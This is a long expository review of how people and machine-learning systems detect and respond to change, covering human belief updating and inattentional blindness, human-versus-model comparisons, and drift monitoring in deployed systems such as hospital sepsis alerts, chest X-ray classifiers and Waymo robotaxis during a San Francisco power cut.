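People also misjudge abrupt changes when they have to estimate the probability of a change. Massey and Wu introduced a task for studying this in 2005, and *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) repeated it with 30 people in a brain scanner. A computer draws ten balls, one at a time. It starts in a "red regime", in which most balls are red, but before each draw it may switch permanently to a "blue regime", in which the proportions are reversed. After each ball, participants estimate the probability that the switch has happened.

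The researchers varied two properties of the system and told participants their values. The chance q of a switch before each draw was 1%, 5% or 10%. The *diagnosticity* d, the ratio of the more common colour to the rarer one, was 1.5, 3 or 9. If P is the probability that the system had already switched by the previous draw, the correct calculation increases P to P + (1 − P)q, converts the result into odds, and then multiplies the odds by d for a blue ball or divides them by d for a red one.

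The correct response to the same ball can therefore vary greatly with q and d. Suppose the first ball is blue. With q = 1% and d = 1.5, the odds of a switch are (0.01/0.99) × 1.5, so the probability is about 1.5%. With q = 10% and d = 9, the odds are (0.1/0.9) × 9 = 1, so the probability is 50%.

Participants revised their beliefs too much in stable systems with uninformative balls and too little in unstable systems with informative ones. Massey and Wu attribute this to **system neglect**, in which people respond mainly to the signals and give too little weight to the system that produces them. To measure it, Wang and colleagues calculated which values of q and d best fit each person's estimates. On average, participants acted as if a 1% chance of switching were about 3.7% and a 10% chance were 6.5%. In the two extreme cases, a blue ball should have multiplied the odds by 1.5 and 9, but the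 fitted values were 1.98 and 3.50.

With those averages, the probability after the first blue ball would be about 7% where the right answer is 1.5%, and about 20% where the right answer is 50%. A reluctance to give extreme answers couldn't explain the second error, because 20% is more extreme than 50%.

The neglect was only partial, since participants gave higher estimates when switches were more likely. It also doesn't seem to be a single trait, because people who most distorted the chance of a switch were not especially likely to distort the diagnosticity.

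Differences between the tasks could explain why people show these biases in the regime task but learn near-optimally in the snowball task. Participants in the regime task received a chance of switching and a colour ratio as numbers and had to report a probability, without learning during the trial whether they were right. In a predictive-inference task, people only have to point to a place, and they see how far off they were after each landing. A task like that of Loosen and colleagues also keeps the amount of scatter and the frequency of jumps constant. Someone who reacted to every system in much the same way could therefore do well, and the neglect would show only if the researchers changed the system.

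### Missing unexpected objects

All of these participants knew that a change might happen and were watching the thing that would change. When people concentrate on something else, they can miss a conspicuous event. In a well-known experiment, people watched a video and counted how often players in white shirts passed a ball, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines **inattentional blindness** as failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to another task.

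Experts can miss unexpected objects even in types of images they know well. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last of five cases. Twenty radiologists, or 83%, didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too.

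With only 24 radiologists, the true share who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Hults and colleagues add that the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions about what participants had seen, but did not specify which answers counted as noticing. Small samples are hard to avoid in this field because each person provides only one valid trial. After someone has noticed a gorilla or been asked about one, a second gorilla is no longer unexpected.

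Radiologists also miss medically relevant findings, not only things like the gorilla that they arguably should filter out. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in scans that included one with a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. This is weaker evidence of inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because radiologists routinely watch for other problems and noticing one abnormality may affect whether they notice the next.

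What people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. When participants tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones, they noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes. By contrast, a meta-analysis found little sign that attention span or general cognitive ability predicts who will notice an unexpected object. Hiring people who score well on tests of these abilities would therefore probably not prevent unexpected objects from being missed.

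The effect of expertise is less clear. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. In contrast, Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in fingerprints more often than novices did. The researchers regard this as a sign of skill at filtering out irrelevant detail. The two results are compatible if experience teaches people what matters in their work, since a gun matters to a police officer but a gorilla doesn't help an analyst match fingerprints. Such experience would do little to help people notice a danger that is new to their profession.

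### Poorer detection after a surprise

One theory holds that people at first perceive what they expect, but that a strong surprise briefly makes their senses more sensitive, so they can take in what has changed. Ward, Simpson and Press (2026), in *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events*, tested this in six experiments and found that surprise instead made people worse at detecting events.

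In the first experiment, small striped patches appeared one after another in roughly the same place on a large circle. Participants pressed one key if the stripes shifted and another if a small ring appeared at the centre. After a run of trials, without warning, either the patches moved a quarter of the way round the circle or the stripes turned by 90 degrees. Participants then became worse at detecting a shift, whether it came 50 or 300 milliseconds after the patch appeared. If surprise sharpens perception after a short delay, they should have become better at detecting the shift at 300 milliseconds.

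The impairment extended beyond the surprising object. In the second and third experiments, which used plain dots instead of patches, people also missed more of the rings at the centre when the dots moved suddenly. The estimated effect was larger when the dots jumped to the opposite side of the circle than when they moved a quarter of the way around it, but the margins of error overlap.

A drop in detections could mean people had become more cautious about pressing a key. If so, they should also have made fewer false alarms, but Ward and colleagues found no such change in the first experiment. This check is not very sensitive, because the false alarm rate averaged only about 1% and had little room to fall.

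The result can be consistent with the finding that people learn most just after a change point, because learning more from an observation doesn't require perceiving it better. In predictive-inference tasks the landing place is easy to see, so a player can give it full weight even if the surprise has made faint signals harder to detect. The impairment depended on experience with change. After a single unannounced change, detection took several trials to recover, but when changes came more often, it recovered immediately.

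## People and machines compared on the same tasks

Few experiments have given people and machines the same unfamiliar material. Most of these measure how accurately people and machines handle the material, and very few test whether they noticed it was unfamiliar. Others change a rule without warning and measure how quickly people and machines adapt, which is only indirect evidence that they noticed the change.

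### Objects in unusual poses

An unusual view of a violin, such as from one end, is a case of covariate shift because the object is still a violin. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, both upright and rotated, against a blank background. For each image, the viewer chose between two names. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise immediately followed each image to interrupt visual processing. When there was no time limit, people took about two seconds per image.

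| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Rotation didn't affect people who had enough time, but it lowered the vision networks' scores by more than 30 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that handles images and text, nearly matched people, so not all machines have this weakness. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, possibly because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong.

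The choice of images favoured people to some extent. The researchers selected the rotated images using another network, EfficientNet, which had misidentified 45 of the 96. For those 45, the wrong answer offered was EfficientNet's own mistake, which similar networks tend to repeat. This explains only part of the gap, because on the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, the five networks averaged 80.0% and people were still close to 100%.

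Viewing time matters when judging claims that machines see as well as people. Ollikka and colleagues point out that in an earlier comparison, where networks matched or outperformed people on distorted images, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. The comparison also used mostly local distortions such as blur, which leave an object's overall shape intact.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they made different errors. To compare errors, the researchers counted two viewers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong, and calculated

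κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two viewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of images. If they actually agree in this way on 79%, κ is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's. All the networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs. Most people misidentified a jellyfish that could be taken for a lampshade.

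### A scale based on human difficulty

An OOD input is hard to define for a person, since nobody has a record of everything that person has seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore rank image distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. Their score is

Δ = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on undistorted images) / s

Here the logit of an accuracy a is log[a/(1 − a)], and s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. Suppose the average logit is 2.94 (95% accuracy) on undistorted images and 1.39 (80% accuracy) on blurred ones. If s is 0.5, the blur has a score of −3.1.

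The researchers scored 65 combinations of distortion type and strength and used a clustering method to sort them into four levels of difficulty. At the most extreme level, people did no better than guessing among the 16 categories, so their errors reveal little about how they see. The pattern of people's errors depended more on the level of difficulty than on the type of distortion. This supports comparing people and models at equal difficulty instead of averaging over all strengths of a distortion such as blur.

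People generally failed on the same images as other people more consistently than any model did. Models trained on both images and text came closest overall. The paper's abstract describes convolutional networks as more human-like than transformers on moderately difficult images and less so on harder ones, but its introduction gives the opposite pattern.

The score measures difficulty, which isn't the same as novelty. People can easily see an unknown animal in a clear photograph, and they can struggle to make out something as familiar as a dog in fog. A distortion that doesn't make images harder for people to recognize also scores near zero, even if it was absent from a network's training data. The human data come from the earlier comparison with 200-millisecond views, so an image rated difficult might be easy for someone with two seconds to look at it.

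### Edited Wikipedia passages

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, studied how well language models understand text that people have edited since the models were trained. They took reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia and used the site's revision history to find other versions of each passage that still contained the answer. They measured how similar each version was to the article's text in the model's training data.

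The models' accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one model with 7 billion parameters was right 71.1% of the time for the most similar passages and 12.5% for the least similar. The decline was much smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. People who answered a sample of the same questions showed no consistent decline in accuracy.

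The model scored 12.5% on yes-or-no questions, far below guessing, partly because Wu and colleagues excluded every question it could answer without the passage. If a model always answers "yes", this removes every question for which "yes" is correct, and the model gets all the remaining ones wrong. The low score is therefore consistent with a model that repeats the answer it gave without the passage when the passage looks unfamiliar.

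The human result mainly shows that the edited passages were still answerable. It is weak evidence that people handle novelty better than models do, because the scale measures distance from a model's training text, and a passage far from that text may be just as familiar to a person as one close to it. All eight models had published training data and at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models might be less sensitive to such edits.

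### Noticing changed physics in a game

In all these tests, a viewer or reader could do well without noticing anything unusual. Direct comparisons of how well people and machines notice novelty are rare, apart from the test transcripts on which a simple human baseline beat the best language model. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared them on a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. After some normal levels, something changes permanently. Gravity may point upwards, round wooden objects may become magnetic, the slingshot may move to the other side, or an object may have a new colour. *NovPhy* combined eight such changes with five kinds of task, such as rolling an object into a pig.

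A trial counted as correctly detected only if the player reported no novelty during the normal levels and reported it at least once afterwards. The detection delay was the number of levels after the normal ones, up to and including the level with the first report, so the best possible value was 1. The 47 people correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, with an average delay of 1.07 levels.

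The best program, Datalab, detected about 45% of changes on average, with a delay of about eight levels. When only an object's colour changed, people reported the change in every trial, but Datalab detected only 65% of these changes. A program that signalled changes at random averaged 28%, which suggests how often a detector can succeed by luck.

The programs did badly partly because they monitored only how often they passed a level, like stream monitors that track only a model's errors. People could see an object's new colour before firing a bird. If a program fails most levels both before and after the change, its results barely change, so its detector is likely to miss it. One program always fired directly at the pigs, usually got the same result throughout a trial, and detected only about 15% of the changes.

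The comparison also favoured people. They played one to four normal levels per trial, while the programs played up to 40, and a false alarm on any of these levels spoiled the trial. If a player raises a false alarm on 2% of normal levels and every number of levels is equally likely, about 95% of trials with one to four levels will be free of false alarms, but only about 68% of trials with one to 40. People also had to say after each level whether they had noticed a novelty, so the experiment, unlike studies of inattentional blindness, didn't test whether they would have noticed one unprompted.

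These results are a poor guide to current AI systems. None of the programs was a language model, and Gamage and colleagues measured detection only for the random program and for hand-written strategies from an Angry Birds programming competition. They also tested seven learning programs, but told them when the change occurred and measured only how well the programs adapted.

Two of the learning programs had a component for adapting to novelty. After magnetism was introduced, they passed 75% and 72% of the last 20 changed levels. People played four changed levels and passed 69% of the last two. The programs hadn't reached human performance within their own first four changed levels. With upward gravity or the slingshot on the other side, people passed more than 90% of levels and the programs passed almost none, because the programs relied on a tool that calculated the bird's flight under the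 old conditions.

People could also correct for an error without recognising that new conditions had caused it. In one version, an upward air current became stronger, and players needed to change their aim only slightly. Their success didn't depend on whether they had reported a change.

### Adapting to a changed rule

Researchers have tested language models in psychological experiments in which a rule changes without notice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave 120 people and five models a card-sorting task. In each of 64 rounds, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and must work out from the feedback which attribute counts. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes. Players know that this can happen but not when.

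All the models except DeepSeek-R1 learned the first rule in fewer rounds than people and made more correct matches overall. Most of these models' errors were *perseverative*, meaning the models applied an old rule after it had changed. People more often made errors of other kinds.

Even an ideal player would make mostly perseverative errors after a rule change, so the models' errors don't necessarily show rigidity. A player can discover the change only when a match fails, so every change causes at least one such error. The player then tries one of the other two attributes and is wrong half the time. If each card matches the item in only one attribute, an ideal player averages one perseverative error and half an error of another kind per change. A player who makes few random mistakes will have a similar mix. Li and colleagues conclude that the models adapted to rule changes faster than people,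 but the models received a written record of all earlier rounds, while people had to rely on memory.

Models did worse in a task where a surprise didn't signal a change. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested 110 people, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 rounds of choosing between two options. In one version, the safe option always paid 0, and the risky one had a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10. After each round, the player saw the results of both options. The risky option loses 0.1 per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%.

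When the risky option lost 10, people were more likely to switch in the next round, whichever option they had chosen. Those who had taken the risky option switched away 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a gain. Those who had taken the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time, compared with 48% after a gain. The models instead avoided the risky option in the next round, and this effect almost disappeared one round later. Across four versions of the task, between 78% and 91% of the models' choices matched those of an imaginary player who always picks the option that paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices.

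Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that surprise may not affect language models because they have no expectations about outcomes. This explanation is doubtful because a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so it can assign a low probability to a loss of 10. The experiment shows only that an improbable result didn't make the models switch as people did.

Reversal learning tests whether a person or model can infer a general change from one error. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had people and models learn whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. From time to time, the correct answers to all four words reversed without warning. A learner who realises this after one error can get the other three words right, instead of having to relearn all four separately.

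The researchers classed a session as "inference present" if the player did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the error. In these sessions, people were right on that word more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. One error was therefore usually enough for both to infer the reversal, but selecting sessions this way nearly guarantees that result. In a session with twelve reversals, the player must get at least ten of the twelve words right (83%) to qualify.

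The share of sessions that qualified is better evidence of a difference. It was lower for models than for people, and among open models it rose with size. But the human figure may be too high, because the researchers excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80% and didn't apply that rule to the models.

These results differ partly because a bad outcome means something different in each task. In card sorting and reversal learning, the feedback is always accurate, so when a well-learned response fails, the rule must have changed. In the choice task, a loss of 10 occurred in about one in ten rounds from the start, so it was an oddball rather than a change point, and it was best to keep choosing the safe option.

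Following the latest outcome works well in card sorting and badly in the choice task, so this strategy might explain the models' results in both. This is a conjecture, because the two studies used different models. The strategy isn't enough for reversal learning, where the player has to apply what happened with one word to the others. That may be why many model sessions didn't qualify. Testing the same models on both change points and oddballs, as Nassar and colleagues did with people, would show whether the models can distinguish between them.

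### When people overrule a model

People often work alongside a model and can overrule it when they notice something it doesn't account for. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic subject. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would ignore the equation.

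The broken leg isn't among the equation's inputs, so monitoring those inputs can't reveal the problem, just as it can't reveal concept drift when the distribution of inputs stays the same. The doctor can help because she knows a fact that the equation leaves out, not because she is better at weighing the facts that both use.

The broken leg in Meehl's example is easy to verify, and it is nearly certain to prevent a trip to the cinema. Most reasons for doubting a prediction are much weaker, and Meehl didn't offer the example as a general licence to overrule equations. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to overrule statistical predictions find too many exceptions, and so change more correct predictions than wrong ones.

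For a yes-or-no decision, overruling a model improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases overruled. Suppose the hospital's model correctly decides whether a patient has pneumonia in 900 of 1,000 cases. In ten of the 100 cases it gets wrong, the doctor knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, and she corrects the error. She also overrules the model for 50 other patients on a hunch. If the model is right in 90% of those cases, she corrects five more errors but introduces 45. In total she corrects 15 errors and introduces 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

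Numerical forecasts allow more room for error. Suppose a system predicts sales of 100 units, and a planner who knows about a coming promotion raises this to 140. The new forecast is more accurate if sales exceed 120, the midpoint between the two. The planner can therefore overestimate the effect of the promotion almost twofold and still improve the forecast. Small changes gain little even when they are justified, since raising the forecast from 100 to 102 can reduce the error by at most two units.

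Companies routinely adjust forecasts in this way. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse, probably because planners make large changes when they have definite news, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and small ones in response to random fluctuations.

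Planners' downward adjustments were much more likely to improve accuracy than their upward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards optimism. A planner may be right that conditions have changed but wrong about how much, or may believe they have changed only because they hope so.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When overruling it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm. The other 10% were more accurate, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

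## Detection in deployed systems

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, to warn staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After COVID-19 reached the hospital, nurses reported that the model was raising too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

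Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the false alerts to two effects of the pandemic. It changed which patients were in the hospital, which is a change in P(x), and it changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift.

Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts per day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts per day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this rise came from cancelled operations, which kept healthier patients away. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share only to 14%.

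The researchers didn't check whether the alerts were correct. Many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, so some alerts may have correctly flagged patients in danger. The counts are therefore strong evidence that the pattern of alerts changed, but weaker evidence that the model became less accurate.

A simple chart of the alert rate might have shown the change earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, the rate was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first case. It reached 11% in the second week of the pandemic and 15% in the third. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week. Such a chart needs no labels, though a single hospital's rate would fluctuate more.

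### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a monitor could detect COVID-19 from the images themselves. The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. Like the test of D3M on hospital records, the experiment replayed old data. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They compared the two samples with an MMD test on image features and the classifier's outputs.

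The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. Some delay is unavoidable with this design, because a 30-day period that includes one week of the pandemic consists mostly of images taken before it. The researchers also lengthened any period with fewer than 500 X-rays until it contained 500.

The classifier's nearly unchanged AUROC is weak evidence that it coped with the new disease. The labels came from software that searched the radiologists' reports for the same 14 findings, which didn't include COVID-19. If the classifier correctly marked a cloudy area in the lung, that counted as right, even though it had no output for the disease. The AUROC also doesn't measure the overall level of the predicted probabilities, so it can't show whether they have all become too high.

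Detection depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients had become more common. In further tests, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the later sample with extra patients from one group. With 4,000 images per sample, the monitor detected the change when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to make up 30% and male patients 40%. With 500 images, it never detected the increase in male patients. Collecting 4,000 X-rays may take a large hospital days and a small one months.

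Monitoring the inputs can also be useful when doctors check some of the diagnoses. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of the patients are men. Doctors check 90 men and 10 women each month and find an error rate of 11%. If women then become 90% of the patients and the doctors keep the same sample, they will still find 11%, while the true rate is 19%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that staff should update the sample after an alarm about the inputs.

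A monitor of image features may raise an alarm about a change that doesn't affect the diagnosis. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two public chest X-ray classifiers. They moved the features of 2,000 X-rays in a direction that left every output unchanged, by three different amounts for each classifier. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the logits raised none.

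Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur and changes in contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. The researchers then tested which signals predicted a loss of performance. The change in the classifier's average probabilities best predicted the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The feature signals predicted that rise no better than a constant guess, but one of them was the best predictor of the loss of AUROC. The image changes were artificial, and neither classifier reached the AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance.

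A change in hospital practice does not always trigger a monitor. Finlayson and colleagues list the switch to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, as a typical cause of dataset shift. But when two hospitals made this switch in February 2015, the monitor in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. Staff who know that a laboratory test has changed should therefore check the model even if no alarm goes off.

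### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

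According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), the city's mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.

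Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Waymo classed 1,593 of their stops, each at least two minutes long, as needing outside help, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires. It also says that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

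CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 employees were on duty at any time to help the whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). CBS News also blames the delays on lost mobile connections, while Waymo attributes them to the number of requests.

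Such a team can quickly fall behind if cars request help more often. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and 70 employees each need one minute per request. If each car sends a request after every 15 minutes of driving, about 50 requests arrive per minute and the team keeps up. If each car sends one after every 5 minutes of driving, the team can still answer only 70 per minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 11.4 minutes. In that time, it drives for 5 minutes, waits for about 5.4 and is helped for 1.

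During the power cut, the robotaxis recognised most unlit traffic lights correctly, so detection on single inputs largely worked. But requesting help in doubtful cases works only if few cars need it at once, and a power cut affects hundreds of them together. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have to free particular cars first.

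Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which is a form of stream monitoring. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should also require backup remote staff for such emergencies.

More staff can't help if a car doesn't recognise that something is wrong. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off its freeways after the cars had trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (2026) reports that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update that covers closed freeway lanes and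 intersections where a person directs traffic.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed strong storms from the 1979 to 2015 data they used to train FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. A version trained without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 couldn't accurately forecast later category 5 storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, which suggests that it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

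All versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate for global weather, so an average error score would not have revealed that some made strong storms too weak. A single forecast would not have revealed this either. FourCastNet predicts one future state of the atmosphere without a probability of error, so a forecast that is too weak looks like a correct forecast of a weaker storm. Monitoring the inputs might not reveal the problem in time, because a storm that is still growing can resemble the weak storms in the training data. Meteorologists can see the error clearly once they measure the storm at full strength, but that is too late for a warning.

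### Monitoring software

Existing software for monitoring models implements many of the methods described earlier. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three free libraries on aerial photographs. Alibi-Detect and NannyML compare a batch of new images with a reference sample, while PyTorch-OOD scores each image separately. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others that contained the same classes of scene but differed in appearance. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections.

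The table compares five of the PyTorch-OOD scores on the same network and collection, showing how well each separated new images from familiar ones and how long it took per image.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.724 | 0.830 | 0.25 |
| Largest logit | 0.726 | 0.834 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 0.854 | 3.71 |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 0.839 | 0.69 |
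| ASH | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.99 |

All of these scores are fast to compute, but none separates the images well. One reason may be that researchers designed most of them to find new classes, and these photographs contain no new classes.

The batch tests generally did better, and their detection rates rose as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test in Alibi-Detect did well even with 16. It resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but adds up the gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, needed larger batches. The detection rates cover only batches of new images, so they don't measure how often each test raises false alarms.

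The choice of library affected speed as well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and tests that could use a graphics processor were faster than those that couldn't. The timings exclude feature extraction and the wait for enough images. If a drone takes one photograph per second, a batch of 64 takes about a minute to fill, which delays detection far more than a few milliseconds of computation. Almansour and Tonguz ran the tests on a server-grade graphics processor, and a drone's onboard computer would probably be slower.

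### Abstaining, handing over, falling back and retraining

A model that *abstains* gives no answer for a doubtful input. In a *handover*, a person decides instead, as when a Waymo employee confirms that a car can cross. A *fallback* is a simpler procedure that works without the model's answer. For example, Waymo's cars pulled over and parked, and nurses in Michigan went back to looking for sepsis without the alerts. *Retraining* changes the model itself, so it takes longer and usually needs labelled examples of the new conditions.

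The best response depends on the cause. Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it when a new treatment changes the outcomes. For a new disease, they suggest switching the model off temporarily or retraining it. In a new setting, a hospital can first run the model silently and compare its predictions with the outcomes before any doctor relies on them. Finlayson and colleagues also want clinicians to have an easy way to report problems, as the nurses did in Michigan, where their reports led to the pause.

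### When to refer a case

For single cases, the choice between accepting the model's answer and asking a person depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a doctor's review costs 5 units and a wrong diagnosis costs 100. Let e be the probability that the model's diagnosis is wrong. Accepting the diagnosis has an expected cost of 100e, and a review costs 5 if the doctor is always right. The hospital should therefore refer the X-ray when

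100e > 5, or e > 5%

Suppose an error costs 100, a doctor's review costs 5, and the model has an error probability of 1% on 900 X-rays and 20% on another 100. Accepting every diagnosis leads to 29 errors on average, which cost 2,900. Reviewing every X-ray costs 5,000. Reviewing only the 100 difficult ones costs 500, and the nine errors expected among the rest cost 900, for a total of 1,400. If doctors are wrong in 3% of the cases they review, the expected cost of a review rises to 8, and the error probability above which a review is worthwhile rises from 5% to 8%.

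The loss from requesting a review can also change during an emergency. Suppose an error by a car carries a loss of 100 and a request usually carries a loss of 5, but a backlog leaves the car standing in an intersection and raises the loss from a request to 30. If parking safely carries a loss of 20, the car should now park when its error probability is above 20% and otherwise drive on. A fixed rule of asking whenever the probability exceeds 5% would only lengthen the queue.

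A threshold that once worked can lead to greater losses as a model ages. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, with a risk threshold of 10%. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance. If a missed case is assigned a loss of 100, a 10% threshold implies a loss of 10 for each review. The extra missed case then adds 90 to the total loss, because the hospital does one fewer review, and the false alarms add 70.

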